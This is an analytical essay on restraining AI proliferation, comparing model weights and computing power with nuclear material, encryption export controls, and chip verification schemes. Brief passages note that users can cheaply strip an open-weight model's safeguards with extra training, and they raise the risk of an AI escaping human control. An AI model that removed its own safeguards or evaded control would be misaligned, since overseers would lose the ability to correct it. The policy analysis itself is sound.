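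The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test a copy until 1949. The delay is imperfect evidence that skill matters, because Soviet engineers also had to build reactors and produce the plutonium. Biological weapons are a cleaner test because their raw material can be grown. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes how a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan needed years to produce an anthrax weapon that another Soviet site had already developed, even with that site's documents and help from experienced staff.

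Skill is not a permanent barrier, however. R. Scott Kemp argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that many developing countries can now build simple centrifuges without foreign help, because ordinary engineering has improved while the basic design has stayed the same. He concludes that equipment controls prevent less proliferation than people think, and that states' own reasons for abstaining prevent more.

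Much of the skill in AI comes with the model file. Whoever downloads it gets the result of its developers' practice without having to learn how they trained it, along with skills the model picked up in training, such as how to attack software. In one test by the research group Epoch AI, listed on its *Open-weight models* page, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

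A copied model is less useful for work outside a computer. It can explain to a novice why a culture keeps dying, but it can't supply the germs, the equipment or the manual skill. Ouagrham-Gormley's evidence is therefore more reassuring about biological weapons than about hacking, though it comes from programmes whose staff had no such model to advise them.

### Why nobody can undo a release

Governments have sometimes recovered nuclear equipment after it spread. Libya bought centrifuge parts and a bomb design from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. After Libya gave up its programme in 2003, American aircraft carried much of the equipment to Tennessee. Inspectors could count the crates, and Libya could not use the centrifuges it had handed over to make more.

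A country that hands over a copy of a model's weights may still have others. Nobody can prove that it doesn't, and one copy is enough to make more. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone had put the weights on a public file-sharing network. Meta could ask websites to remove the weights, but it could not delete the copies people had already downloaded.

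The slow uninvention that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe depends on weapons designers retiring, so it would not happen to an open-weight model while people still had computers able to run it. A released model can even become more dangerous. Klyman and Piliero note that users can cheaply remove its safeguards with a little extra training, and users can also connect it to better tools.

Stopping new models is therefore much easier than rolling back old ones, because a government has to find only the few organisations able to train a new model, whereas it would have to find every copy of an old one. This is a good reason to let people keep the AI they already have, as Scher and colleagues propose.

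Models with private weights are an intermediate case. The developer can withdraw one from sale or add safeguards later, because customers never receive the weights. This works only until the weights are leaked or stolen, or someone trains an equally capable open-weight model.

### How long private models stay ahead

Researchers estimate how far open-weight models trail by measuring how long ago the best private models reached the same scores. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the gap averaged four months on an index that combines many tests. The difference in ability was about as large as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

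Estimates of the gap are slightly longer for cyber skills. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one such estimate from a British government institute. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests and finds a larger gap on tests that developers can't see in advance.

| Source | Ability tested | Gap |
|---|---|---|
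| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| UK institute, in Semafor, August 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Various, public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, undated | Various, private tests | 8 to 10 months |

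The results on private tests are probably more reliable, because developers can tune a model to a public test or accidentally train it on the answers. All these estimates compare only released models. Companies have stronger unreleased ones, so the gap between open-weight models and the best in existence is larger than estimated.

Even with these corrections, holding back a private model seems to delay the spread of its abilities by months rather than years. The delay also depends on what the makers of open-weight models do. Many of the leading makers are Chinese, and open-weight models could fall further behind if these companies lose access to chips or stop publishing their weights.

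Running costs fall too. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from a year or less earlier. Someone who can't afford eight accelerators may therefore be able to run an equally capable model on a consumer card if they wait about a year.

### When encryption was a munition

The US government has tried to hold back software before. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and for decades most of its users were armies, diplomats and banks. The government put encryption on the Munitions List, along with tanks and missiles. Exporters needed a licence from the State Department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that breaks foreign codes.

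Academics began to undermine this arrangement in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption, which lets people who have never met communicate in secret. The next year an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing such work could violate the arms export rules. The researchers published anyway. In 1981 a committee that included academics recommended that authors voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, but the agency had no power to make them do so.

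In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program that gave ordinary computer users strong encryption. Others put it on the internet, and people abroad were soon using it. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years, then dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Meanwhile, MIT Press had published PGP's source code (the instructions as programmers write them) as a book, because the export rules didn't cover printed matter. Volunteers in Europe later scanned about 6,000 pages of a newer version and turned them back into a working program.

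The rules became hard to defend. In 1994 the State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook on cryptography but not a disk containing the same code. Karn sued and lost in the trial court. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein, who wanted to publish an encryption program, also sued, and in 1996 a federal judge ruled that source code was speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. An appeals court agreed in 1999, then withdrew its opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the Constitution protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger.

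The government was already loosening its export rules. In 1996 President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's less strict system. In January 2000 the department let companies export retail encryption products with keys of any length to nearly every country after a single review, and let people post public source code if they notified the government. The higher courts never settled whether the old rules had been constitutional.

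The controls had not contained the ideas or a free program, but they did affect what large companies sold. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, sold Americans a version with 128-bit keys and gave most foreigners one with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values. In 1995 the French student Damien Doligez found one in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 computers. Finding a 128-bit key at the same speed would take about 10^26 times as long.

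A National Research Council committee concluded in *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) that export controls had delayed the spread of strong encryption and given the government influence over the industry, but it still recommended relaxing them. By 1999, researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, so foreign customers often had an alternative. The weaker encryption allowed for export also did lasting damage. In 2015, 15 years after the rules had changed, researchers found that attackers could trick many web servers into using the old export-grade keys.

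The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan offer this history as a warning in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They note that encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking once it was free of these restrictions.

The precedent is less discouraging for AI than it looks. One person could write PGP on a home computer, so the government could never have controlled every source of strong encryption. A leading AI model is as easy to copy as PGP but much more expensive to create, and the few companies that can create one have as much to lose as Netscape had. The free-speech argument is also weaker for AI. The courts protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, whereas nobody can read a trillion weights. But once someone publishes the weights, a government faces the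 same problem it had with PGP.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered too good at hacking to sell generally. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software first. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, which put the model about seven months ahead of the trend, but did not establish how much better it was at finding them in practice.

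On 9 June Anthropic put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale. Anthropic had therefore held back this class of model for about two months, and it still restricted some uses through safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Those safeguards work only while the weights stay private. OpenAI has since done something similar. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that the company planned to release its Astra model widely but limit its strongest hacking abilities at first to trusted testers.

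Defenders' whole head start was longer than two months. Epoch AI estimated in October that the best open-weight model had reached the cyber skills that leading private models had in March or April, around when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. This suggests that defenders had roughly half a year before anyone could download something comparable, though it doesn't establish that the open-weight model matched Mythos Preview itself.

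Defenders didn't use all of the delay well. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), in Infosecurity Magazine, describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck. In November the firm counted 217 flaws that Anthropic's public ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. The ledger may omit some fixes. Still, a model can evidently find flaws much faster than people repair them, and a delay protects only those who finish their repairs before it ends.

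### Withholding an attack on encryption

In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had independently found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that internet users rely on. They told the US government first, and they have not published their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries. Three days before the announcement, the NSA and two other federal offices said in a joint statement that they saw no immediate and widespread threat.

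Anthropic had been more open about less dangerous results. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* describes two attacks that Mythos Preview helped find. One was on HAWK, a new method for signing digital documents, and the other was on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

In November the company found a possible attack on some of the mathematics behind post-quantum cryptography, the new standards meant to withstand quantum computers. *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* (Knodel, 2026) reports that the company first showed the work privately to several cryptographers. The company then published it while an independent group explained why the attack wasn't practical.

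Secrecy is more useful for the December findings because it gives organisations time to switch to the post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics without these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027. But a spy agency that has already recorded encrypted messages could read them whenever it learns the method, even if the sender has since switched.

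The main threat to the secret is that someone else will discover the same thing, as two companies already have. This has happened before in cryptography. The mathematician Clifford Cocks devised a form of public-key encryption at GCHQ, Britain's code-breaking agency, in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT invented essentially the same system in 1977. Secrecy lasted longer for differential cryptanalysis, a method of attacking ciphers. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974 but kept quiet at the NSA's request, and academics published it only around 1990.

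How long a secret lasts depends largely on how many others are looking. If n groups each have a chance p of finding it in any month, and they work independently, the chance that it survives for m months is

(1 − p)^(n × m)

Suppose each group looking for the secret independently has a 5 per cent chance of finding it in any given month. The secret then has a 54 per cent chance of surviving six months if two groups are looking, and less than 5 per cent if ten are. These numbers are made up, but AI plausibly increases both the number of groups and each group's chance of success. Few people outside government could do this work in the 1970s, whereas a capable model lets many more groups try, and they know from the public announcement that there is something to find.

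The US government has also tried to slow AI code-breaking research itself. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials and AI companies had discussed the problem privately since the summer, and that the government asked the companies to pause the research. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China could steal it. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) recounts a later Reuters report that Anthropic had been holding off since October and that Google had almost stopped in November. The NSA is now considering rules that would go well beyond the voluntary scheme of 1981, requiring security clearances for sensitive code-breaking research and giving the agency the first look at significant findings.

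The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser objects to slowing research. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supports caution in disclosing dangerous findings but argues that no one can assume such discoveries will stay within a few laboratories or one country. People trust a cipher because many experts have tried to break it and failed, and a pause would stop the tests that reveal which ciphers need replacing. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products.)

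Goldwasser's distinction between disclosure and discovery is sensible. Withholding a method does defenders little harm if they know which systems to replace. Pausing the research is harder to justify, unless spies are so likely to steal the findings that the companies would in effect be working for an adversary. The NSA evidently takes that possibility seriously, but outsiders can't judge how well the companies guard their work.

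### Is a delay of months worth having?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should mostly stop trying to limit who has powerful AI and instead prepare society to withstand its misuse. They call the first approach nonproliferation and the second resilience. Resilience includes paying people to report software flaws, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and helping hospitals and power companies defend their networks. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, and many would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

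Critics of nonproliferation have two main objections. The first is that it would be hard to enforce, because the methods are widely known, costs keep falling, and criminals can ignore licences. Governments would have to keep extending their controls, first to open-weight models and perhaps later to what researchers may publish. The second is that it would be brittle. If everyone relies on a few companies to keep dangerous models private, a single theft or a cheaper training method could remove the protection at once, and society would be less prepared because it had counted on those companies. A flaw in one widely used model could also affect everyone who depended on it.

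The brittleness objection is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, and LLaMA shows how quickly secrecy can fail. But the objection doesn't show that delay is worthless. In the later essay, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that restricting access to advanced models may help in the short run, and that testing models before release could give defenders more time. They maintain that if controls can provide only a few months, the urgent priority is to prepare for the end of those months.

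Nonproliferation and resilience strengthen each other, because nonproliferation gives defenders more time to repair vulnerable systems and resilience funding lets them repair more each month. Suppose defenders repair a tenth of the remaining vulnerable systems each month. After a six-month delay, 53 per cent are still exposed. If better funding lets them repair a third each month, only 9 per cent are. Without any delay, all the systems are exposed on the first day, however good the funding. A government that neglects either approach therefore wastes some of its spending on the other.

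Six months may be enough for a browser maker to fix a known flaw, and perhaps for Anthropic and OpenAI to replace most of their encryption, but hospitals and water companies are likely to need longer to strengthen their defences. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). If they are right, even a short delay is valuable.

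Narayanan and Kapoor are also more optimistic about cyber defence than the evidence from 2026 supports. They point out that automated tools for finding flaws have outperformed people for years, and that releasing these tools freely mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems best. But an attacker can use a flaw as soon as it is found, while a defender still has to fix it and get the update to users. The Firefox attacks exploited that delay, and the backlog from Project Glasswing suggests it is often long.

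Their case also depends on the kind of danger. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the risk of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control speculative, and worry more about how people will use AI. They acknowledge that encouraging open-weight models, which they favour for resilience, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Someone who takes that danger seriously can't rely on a defence that improves with each attack people survive. Keeping the weights private wouldn't help much either if the danger came from a system running inside the company that made it. Restraint would then have to come before training, when there is no file to copy.

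## Is computing power to AI what fissile material is to the bomb?

Many people who want to restrain AI propose controlling the chips that train leading models the way governments control fissile material, because nobody can copy the chips or send them over the internet.

### Four properties of compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case that compute is the best point at which to control AI. It gives four reasons. First, a large cluster is hard to hide. By the paper's figures, 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts even without cooling, so the owner needs a big building, a power connection and permits. Second, compute is excludable, meaning that whoever has a chip can stop others from using it. A chip that is busy with one job also can't do another, whereas any number of people can use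 a published algorithm at once. Third, officials can measure compute by counting chips and multiplying by their speed, while researchers' talent has no comparable unit. Fourth, a few companies control essential steps in making the chips.

Sastry and colleagues rate each input to AI as high, medium or low on these properties. Compute rates high on all four, while data, algorithms and talent don't rate high on any. The ratings are their own judgements, but the ranking is hard to dispute.

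Satellite photographs reveal most large data centres, but someone could build one underground or inside another industrial site, although Sastry and colleagues knew of no AI supercomputer hidden underground. Even when a data centre is visible, a photograph may not show whether it holds AI chips, and most large data centres run ordinary software.

Clusters have since grown, which makes them harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had the computing power of about 500,000 H100 chips by the end of 2025.

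### Who makes and owns the chips

A designer such as Nvidia lays out a chip's circuits, then pays a factory to print them on silicon. For the most advanced chips, factories use extreme ultraviolet light machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Developing these machines took decades and billions of dollars, so a rival is unlikely to appear quickly. TSMC in Taiwan is the leading factory owner. Sastry and colleagues put its share of contract manufacturing for the most advanced chips at about 90 per cent in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. In a June 2025 article in AI Frontiers, Kahn and Horowitz still described ASML and TSMC as dominant.

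Chip design has become less concentrated. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at more than 90 per cent. That figure excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves, which have become important. Nvidia's chips now supply somewhat over 60 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI found that Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly on its own chips. A control that relied on Nvidia alone would miss a large part of the total. Controls at the factory would miss less, because Google, Amazon and Nvidia all depend on TSMC to make their chips.

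Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Inspectors could cover most of it by dealing with those five companies. The other 29 per cent is still large, equivalent to nearly 6 million H100 chips.

### From ore to fuel, and from chips to a model

Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium in an appendix. Miners dig up uranium ore, mills turn it into yellowcake powder, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel or bomb material. In AI, factories turn raw materials into chips, which developers use to train models that may or may not reach a dangerous level of capability. Both processes are slow and expensive, and governments can monitor each stage. They already track uranium with export controls, serial numbers, inspections and careful records,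 and Sastry and colleagues think governments could track chips from the factory to the data centre in a similar way.

In one respect, chips are easier to control than many goods that could help someone make a bomb, because some stages of chipmaking have only one company. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose member countries coordinate their nuclear exports, lists dual-use goods with potential uses in bomb-making. Each of these goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, so a buyer refused by one can try another.

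A chip is more like a centrifuge than like fissile material because, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge, it is where the process happens, not the material that goes through it. By the same analogy, a data centre resembles an enrichment plant, and the finished model corresponds to the enriched uranium. Nuclear inspectors monitor both the plant and the uranium, which they can weigh and seal. An AI inspector could do this with the chips but not with the model.

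If chips are like centrifuges, R. Scott Kemp's doubts about equipment controls apply to AI as well. But far fewer organisations can make a leading AI chip than a simple centrifuge.

Sastry and colleagues concede two other limits to the comparison. Smuggled chips are harder to spot than uranium or plutonium, whose radiation helps officials detect them at borders and inspectors identify them. Nuclear history also has no real parallel to the release of a model's weights, which lets others skip the training, so control over compute works only for models whose weights stay private.

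### How much would a violator need?

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Moore (2025) points out in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* that it is a yardstick for inspectors, not the minimum needed for a weapon. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium.

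To get a comparable quantity for AI, suppose that an agreement forbids training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law. A violator wants to finish one in 90 days, which is about 7.8 million seconds. Each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's top speed. The number of chips needed is

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 32,000

The table compares these amounts with existing stocks. The nuclear figures are for the start of 2025 and come from *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. The chip figures are for the end of 2025. The OpenAI figure comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the other two come from Epoch AI's earlier article.

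| Stock | Size | Amount a violator needs | Share of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly enriched uranium, worldwide | 1,240 tonnes | 25 kg | 0.002% |
| Highly enriched uranium in states without nuclear weapons | 4 tonnes | 25 kg | 0.6% |
| Separated plutonium, worldwide | 570 tonnes | 8 kg | 0.001% |
| Separated plutonium owned by states without nuclear weapons | 47 tonnes | 8 kg | 0.02% |
| AI chips sold, worldwide | 20 million H100-equivalents | 32,000 | 0.16% |
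| AI chips in operation, worldwide | 16 million H100-equivalents | 32,000 | 0.2% |
| AI chips used by OpenAI | 1.7 million H100-equivalents | 32,000 | 1.8% |

These shares are approximate. The uranium stocks include some uranium-238, so the true share for a bomb is slightly higher. Epoch AI's estimates for each type of chip are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction.

A forbidden training run would need about 80 times as large a share of the world's AI chips as a bomb would need of the world's highly enriched uranium. It would also be much harder to hide. Twenty-five kilograms of uranium metal fills less than a litre and a half. 32,000 chips draw about 41 megawatts, at the rate Sastry and colleagues give for H100 systems, which is about as much as 32,000 American homes use.

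This is reassuring about newcomers, who would have to gather the chips and find somewhere to run them, but much less so about the companies that already have them. OpenAI would need less than a fiftieth of its chips for the forbidden run. If it could use all of them at once, the run would take under two days.

Nuclear inspectors mostly avoid this problem because they don't watch the whole world's stock. According to IPFM, all the highly enriched uranium in states without nuclear weapons is under international safeguards, along with 3.8 tonnes in France. Together that is less than 8 of the world's 1,240 tonnes. The nuclear-armed states keep the rest, nearly all of it in weapons or available for them. So the IAEA watches countries that have promised not to build a bomb and have very little bomb material. Inspectors enforcing an agreement to limit the most advanced AI would have to watch those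 with the most chips. In that respect, the agreement would be more like the treaties in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their own missiles.

The fissile material in one bomb remains about the same share of the world stock, because few countries still make more for weapons. But the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If that growth has happened, 32,000 chips are now about 0.05 per cent of the total.

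Inspectors also need to know how quickly a violator could finish. The IAEA estimates that turning highly enriched uranium metal into bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days, while starting from low-enriched uranium takes 3 to 12 months. It uses these times to decide how often to inspect. For AI, the time depends on the number of chips. A training run that takes 32,000 chips 90 days would take 320,000 chips about nine days. Monthly inspections could catch the longer run in progress, but the shorter one might start and finish between visits.

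People have to choose these thresholds, and stricter ones cost more to enforce. Moore explains that if the IAEA halved its figure for plutonium, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it doesn't have the money to do. If an AI agreement lowered its limit tenfold, to 10^25 FLOP, inspectors would have to look for clusters of 3,200 chips, which far more companies have. The IAEA's uranium and plutonium figures have stayed the same since 1980, but an AI limit would probably have to change much more often because better algorithms keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

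### Keeping accounts of chips

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, asks whether inspectors could track chips as they track nuclear material. Both tasks require inspectors to watch companies as well as governments, check equipment that also has legitimate uses, and protect secrets while trying to detect cheating by a determined state. Chips have a more concentrated supply chain, but centrifuges scatter distinctive uranium particles that inspectors can collect some distance away, and AI chips have no obvious equivalent. Inspectors of AI chips would also have to work out what a computer was doing, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do.

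Baker adapts nuclear verification methods to count AI chips. Countries would declare where their chips are, and each chip would have a unique identifier. Inspectors would pick identifiers at random, ask to see those chips and check that nobody had tampered with them. They would also monitor the factories to see whether more chips were leaving than the owners reported.

Random checks are surprisingly efficient. If a fraction f of the chips break the rules and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of finding at least one offender is

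1 − (1 − f)^n

If 32,000 of 20 million chips break the rules, inspectors who check about 1,440 at random have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. Baker also considers a much harder case, in which 10,000 to 100,000 of 2.5 billion chips break the rules. Inspectors would then have to check between 58,000 and 580,000 chips a year. Baker roughly estimates that the IAEA already examines about 140,000 items a year, so even this workload is not wildly beyond what governments have paid for. But random checks can't find undeclared chips, because inspectors choose from a list of declared ones. For undeclared chips, Baker relies on factory controls, satellites, informants and the right to inspect suspicious sites.

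Baker's optimism comes from the record of nuclear inspections. The strongest systems have had no known major failures, although undetected cheating would not appear in that record. Weaker systems did fail. The IAEA at first concentrated on sites that countries had declared, and Iraq came close to a bomb by working in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited. After Iraq's defeat in 1991 exposed the programme, governments gave the IAEA more power to look for secret sites. Baker concludes that governments should set up a limited inspection system for AI early and make it easy to strengthen later.

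In Baker's plan, counting chips is easier than checking what they have been used for. To check their use, Baker would build in a mechanism such as a tamper-evident log of their activity. Inspectors would need a way to read the log without learning the owner's secrets, and Baker's optimistic conclusion depends on someone developing one.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a more selective plan called "compute security", under which governments would treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence naming the chips and their buyer, though trusted companies could skip this if they reported every resale or move. Officers would visit data centres to check the chips against the records, and tamper-evident cameras would monitor the chips between visits. When an owner declared a chip obsolete, officials would confirm its disposal so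 that nobody could quietly resell it.

Hendrycks and colleagues also propose using chips to help enforce restrictions on their own use, which uranium can't do. A chip can estimate its location by timing signals from several known places. The estimate is accurate only to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, but that is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in. Manufacturers could program chips to shut down in countries where they aren't allowed, or to stop working unless someone regularly renewed their permission. Hendrycks and colleagues think software updates could add these features to existing chips.

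Compute security is meant to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states. For the great powers, Hendrycks and colleagues rely on deterrence, with each side ready to sabotage a rival's attempt at superintelligence. This limited aim strengthens their comparison with uranium, because the nuclear system also works mainly by keeping material from countries that don't have it. But a terrorist group that stole a model would need only enough chips to run it, so the plan also includes better protection of model weights and safeguards against misuse.

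Comparing compute's effect on a model's capability to the effect that the amount of fissile material has on a bomb's yield takes the analogy too far. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 64 kilograms of uranium, yet the Nagasaki bomb produced a bigger explosion from about 6 kilograms of plutonium. A bomb's yield also depends heavily on its design, and so does a model's capability.

### Where chips are unlike uranium

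Enriched uranium has few uses besides bombs, ship engines and reactors. The electricity that reactors generate has countless uses, but a government can make sure that uranium goes only into power stations without monitoring how anybody uses the electricity. AI chips are themselves general-purpose, so to make sure that people use them only for approved work, someone would have to inspect the work.

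Critics of strict chip controls conclude that the uranium precedent doesn't make such controls any less draconian. They say nobody has found a technical way to identify only the dangerous computing jobs and keep the others private. They also fear that whoever ran the controls would gain enormous power over the economy and could use it to entrench an authoritarian government. Sastry and colleagues also take these dangers seriously. They would exempt small-scale computing and ordinary chips, and reserve controls for harms too large to repair afterwards.

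That exemption protects people at home, but many innocent users would still be monitored. Epoch AI's estimates for the five leading AI developers add up to about 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. The rest ran social media feeds and smaller companies' models, among other things. Limiting the size of training runs would be less intrusive than banning harmful uses, but inspectors would still have to distinguish a forbidden run from all the other computing in the building.

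Kahn and Horowitz describe the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get without them. They argue that the few countries that dominate chipmaking can't count on such control for long, because their restrictions give others a reason to develop substitutes. Knowledge of how to make slightly less advanced chips is already spreading. They add that if open-weight models become good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces, states will have less reason to stockpile the best chips.

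How soon others catch up depends largely on Chinese chipmaking. Losing the monopoly would weaken some kinds of control more than others. A country can't withhold chips from a rival that makes its own, but the two could still agree to count each other's chips, as the Americans and Soviets counted each other's missiles after both could build them. Such counting depends more on chips coming from a few large factories than on all those factories being in friendly countries.

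A third difference is that a forbidden training run doesn't use up the chips. If someone diverts uranium into a bomb, inspectors who weigh the remaining stock can find that some is missing. But a company could use its chips for a forbidden training run and put them back to work for customers the next day, and inspectors would still find every chip in its place. Counting chips can therefore reveal smuggling, but it can't show that the owner has obeyed a limit on training.

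Chips do age much faster than bomb material. Uranium-235 takes about 700 million years to lose half its atoms, so the uranium that governments enriched in the 1950s is as dangerous now as it was then. When the world's compute triples in a year, two thirds of it is less than a year old. At that rate, a country that had 9 per cent of the world's compute and then got no new chips for two years would be left with 1 per cent. Denying chips to a country therefore quickly weakens its position in a race. But it doesn't take away the chips the country already has, and 32,000 of them could still carry out the run in the example.

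### Seeing the building but not the work

Inspectors who knew where every chip was would still have to find out what the chips were doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) explores this problem through a modest hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Both could keep developing AI, but each would declare its large training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, so that neither could surprise the other.

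Outsiders can observe a training cluster's power lines and cooling, because it is a large industrial site. But the same cluster might be working on a commercial product, permitted research, intelligence analysis or a military project. To tell whether a training run stayed within the limit, a monitor might want to know how the chips are connected, how busy they are and what they are computing. This information would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading company trains its models. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security. It is severe here, as Vaynman and Volpe's theory predicts, because so many other activities depend on the same equipment.

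Daley argues that better monitoring can make agreement harder. Even if a data centre reports only totals, a rival with better analysis could combine them with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements to work out how often a company runs experiments. The rival could also keep the data and analyse it again in ten years with better AI. A government that expects this will hand over less. The other side then doubts its compliance more and asks for more access, which makes the first government more worried about spying.

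Politicians can keep this cycle going because they decide how much doubt is acceptable. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered to allow three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that neither number was based on seismic measurements. They disagreed about other things too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that would have required inspections. Opponents of a total ban could always point to some way of muffling an explosion and demand certainty that it was impossible. Opponents of an AI agreement could do the same with every imaginable way of hiding a training run.

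Daley's account is plausible, but it depends on how the monitoring works. Monitoring from outside can make an agreement easier to reach, as spy satellites probably did for the missile limits of the early 1970s. Agreement becomes harder when analysis can extract more secrets from whatever a government agrees to hand over. For AI, outside observation can reveal the size of a cluster and roughly how much power it uses, but little about the computation, which is what the agreement would limit.

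Daley proposes monitoring that separates evidence of compliance from everything else and lets the inspected country check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. Daley admits that whether this could work against a hostile state is still conjecture. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system might one day inspect a site's code and report only whether the site complied, though they call the idea speculative. If both governments could trust such a system, it would be close to the ideal inspection in Coe and Vaynman's model.

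The two governments could test monitoring methods together before they agree on any limits. An international group of scientists did this for nuclear tests, and negotiators later used its work in the comprehensive test ban treaty of 1996. The group took about twenty years, which Daley considers far too slow for AI. The monitoring would also have to detect a forbidden run before the developer had finished and copied the model, or the other side would learn of it too late to prevent it.

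### What carries over

Computing power resembles fissile material in the ways that help a government keep a technology from newcomers. AI chips are physical, countable and hard to make, and few companies can supply them. In some ways they are easier to control than fissile material, since a large cluster is easier to find than a lump of metal and chipmaking has fewer suppliers. The comparison fails when inspectors need to know what someone has done with the material. They can measure how far uranium has been enriched and detect diversion when a stock comes up short, but they can't tell what a chip has computed by examining it.

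An agreement could get round this by limiting the chips instead of their use. The 2015 deal with Iran similarly limited the number of centrifuges, which inspectors could count. Governments could cap the number of AI chips that each side runs, or the size of the largest clusters, and would then need to know much less about what the chips were doing. But Iran had no power stations that needed the fuel its idle centrifuges might have made, whereas AI companies have paying customers for nearly every chip they can get.

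## How fast do better algorithms wear down a limit on computing power?

A cap on chips can prevent a dangerous model only while training one requires more chips than anyone could gather in secret. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb, which the IAEA puts at 25 kilograms, hardly changes. A chain reaction grows only if enough of the neutrons from each fission hit another nucleus before they escape, which takes a minimum mass of metal. Surrounding the metal with a material that reflects neutrons, or compressing it with explosives, reduces that mass, but American designers already knew both methods in 1945.

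AI has no known minimum of this kind. Researchers keep finding better network designs, training methods and data, so training an equally capable model takes less computing each year. The training run in the earlier example needs 32,000 chips for 90 days. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, the same capability takes 3,200 chips after one year and 32 after three. Those 32 chips would draw about 41 kilowatts and would be too small an installation to identify by satellite.

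### The catch-up calculation

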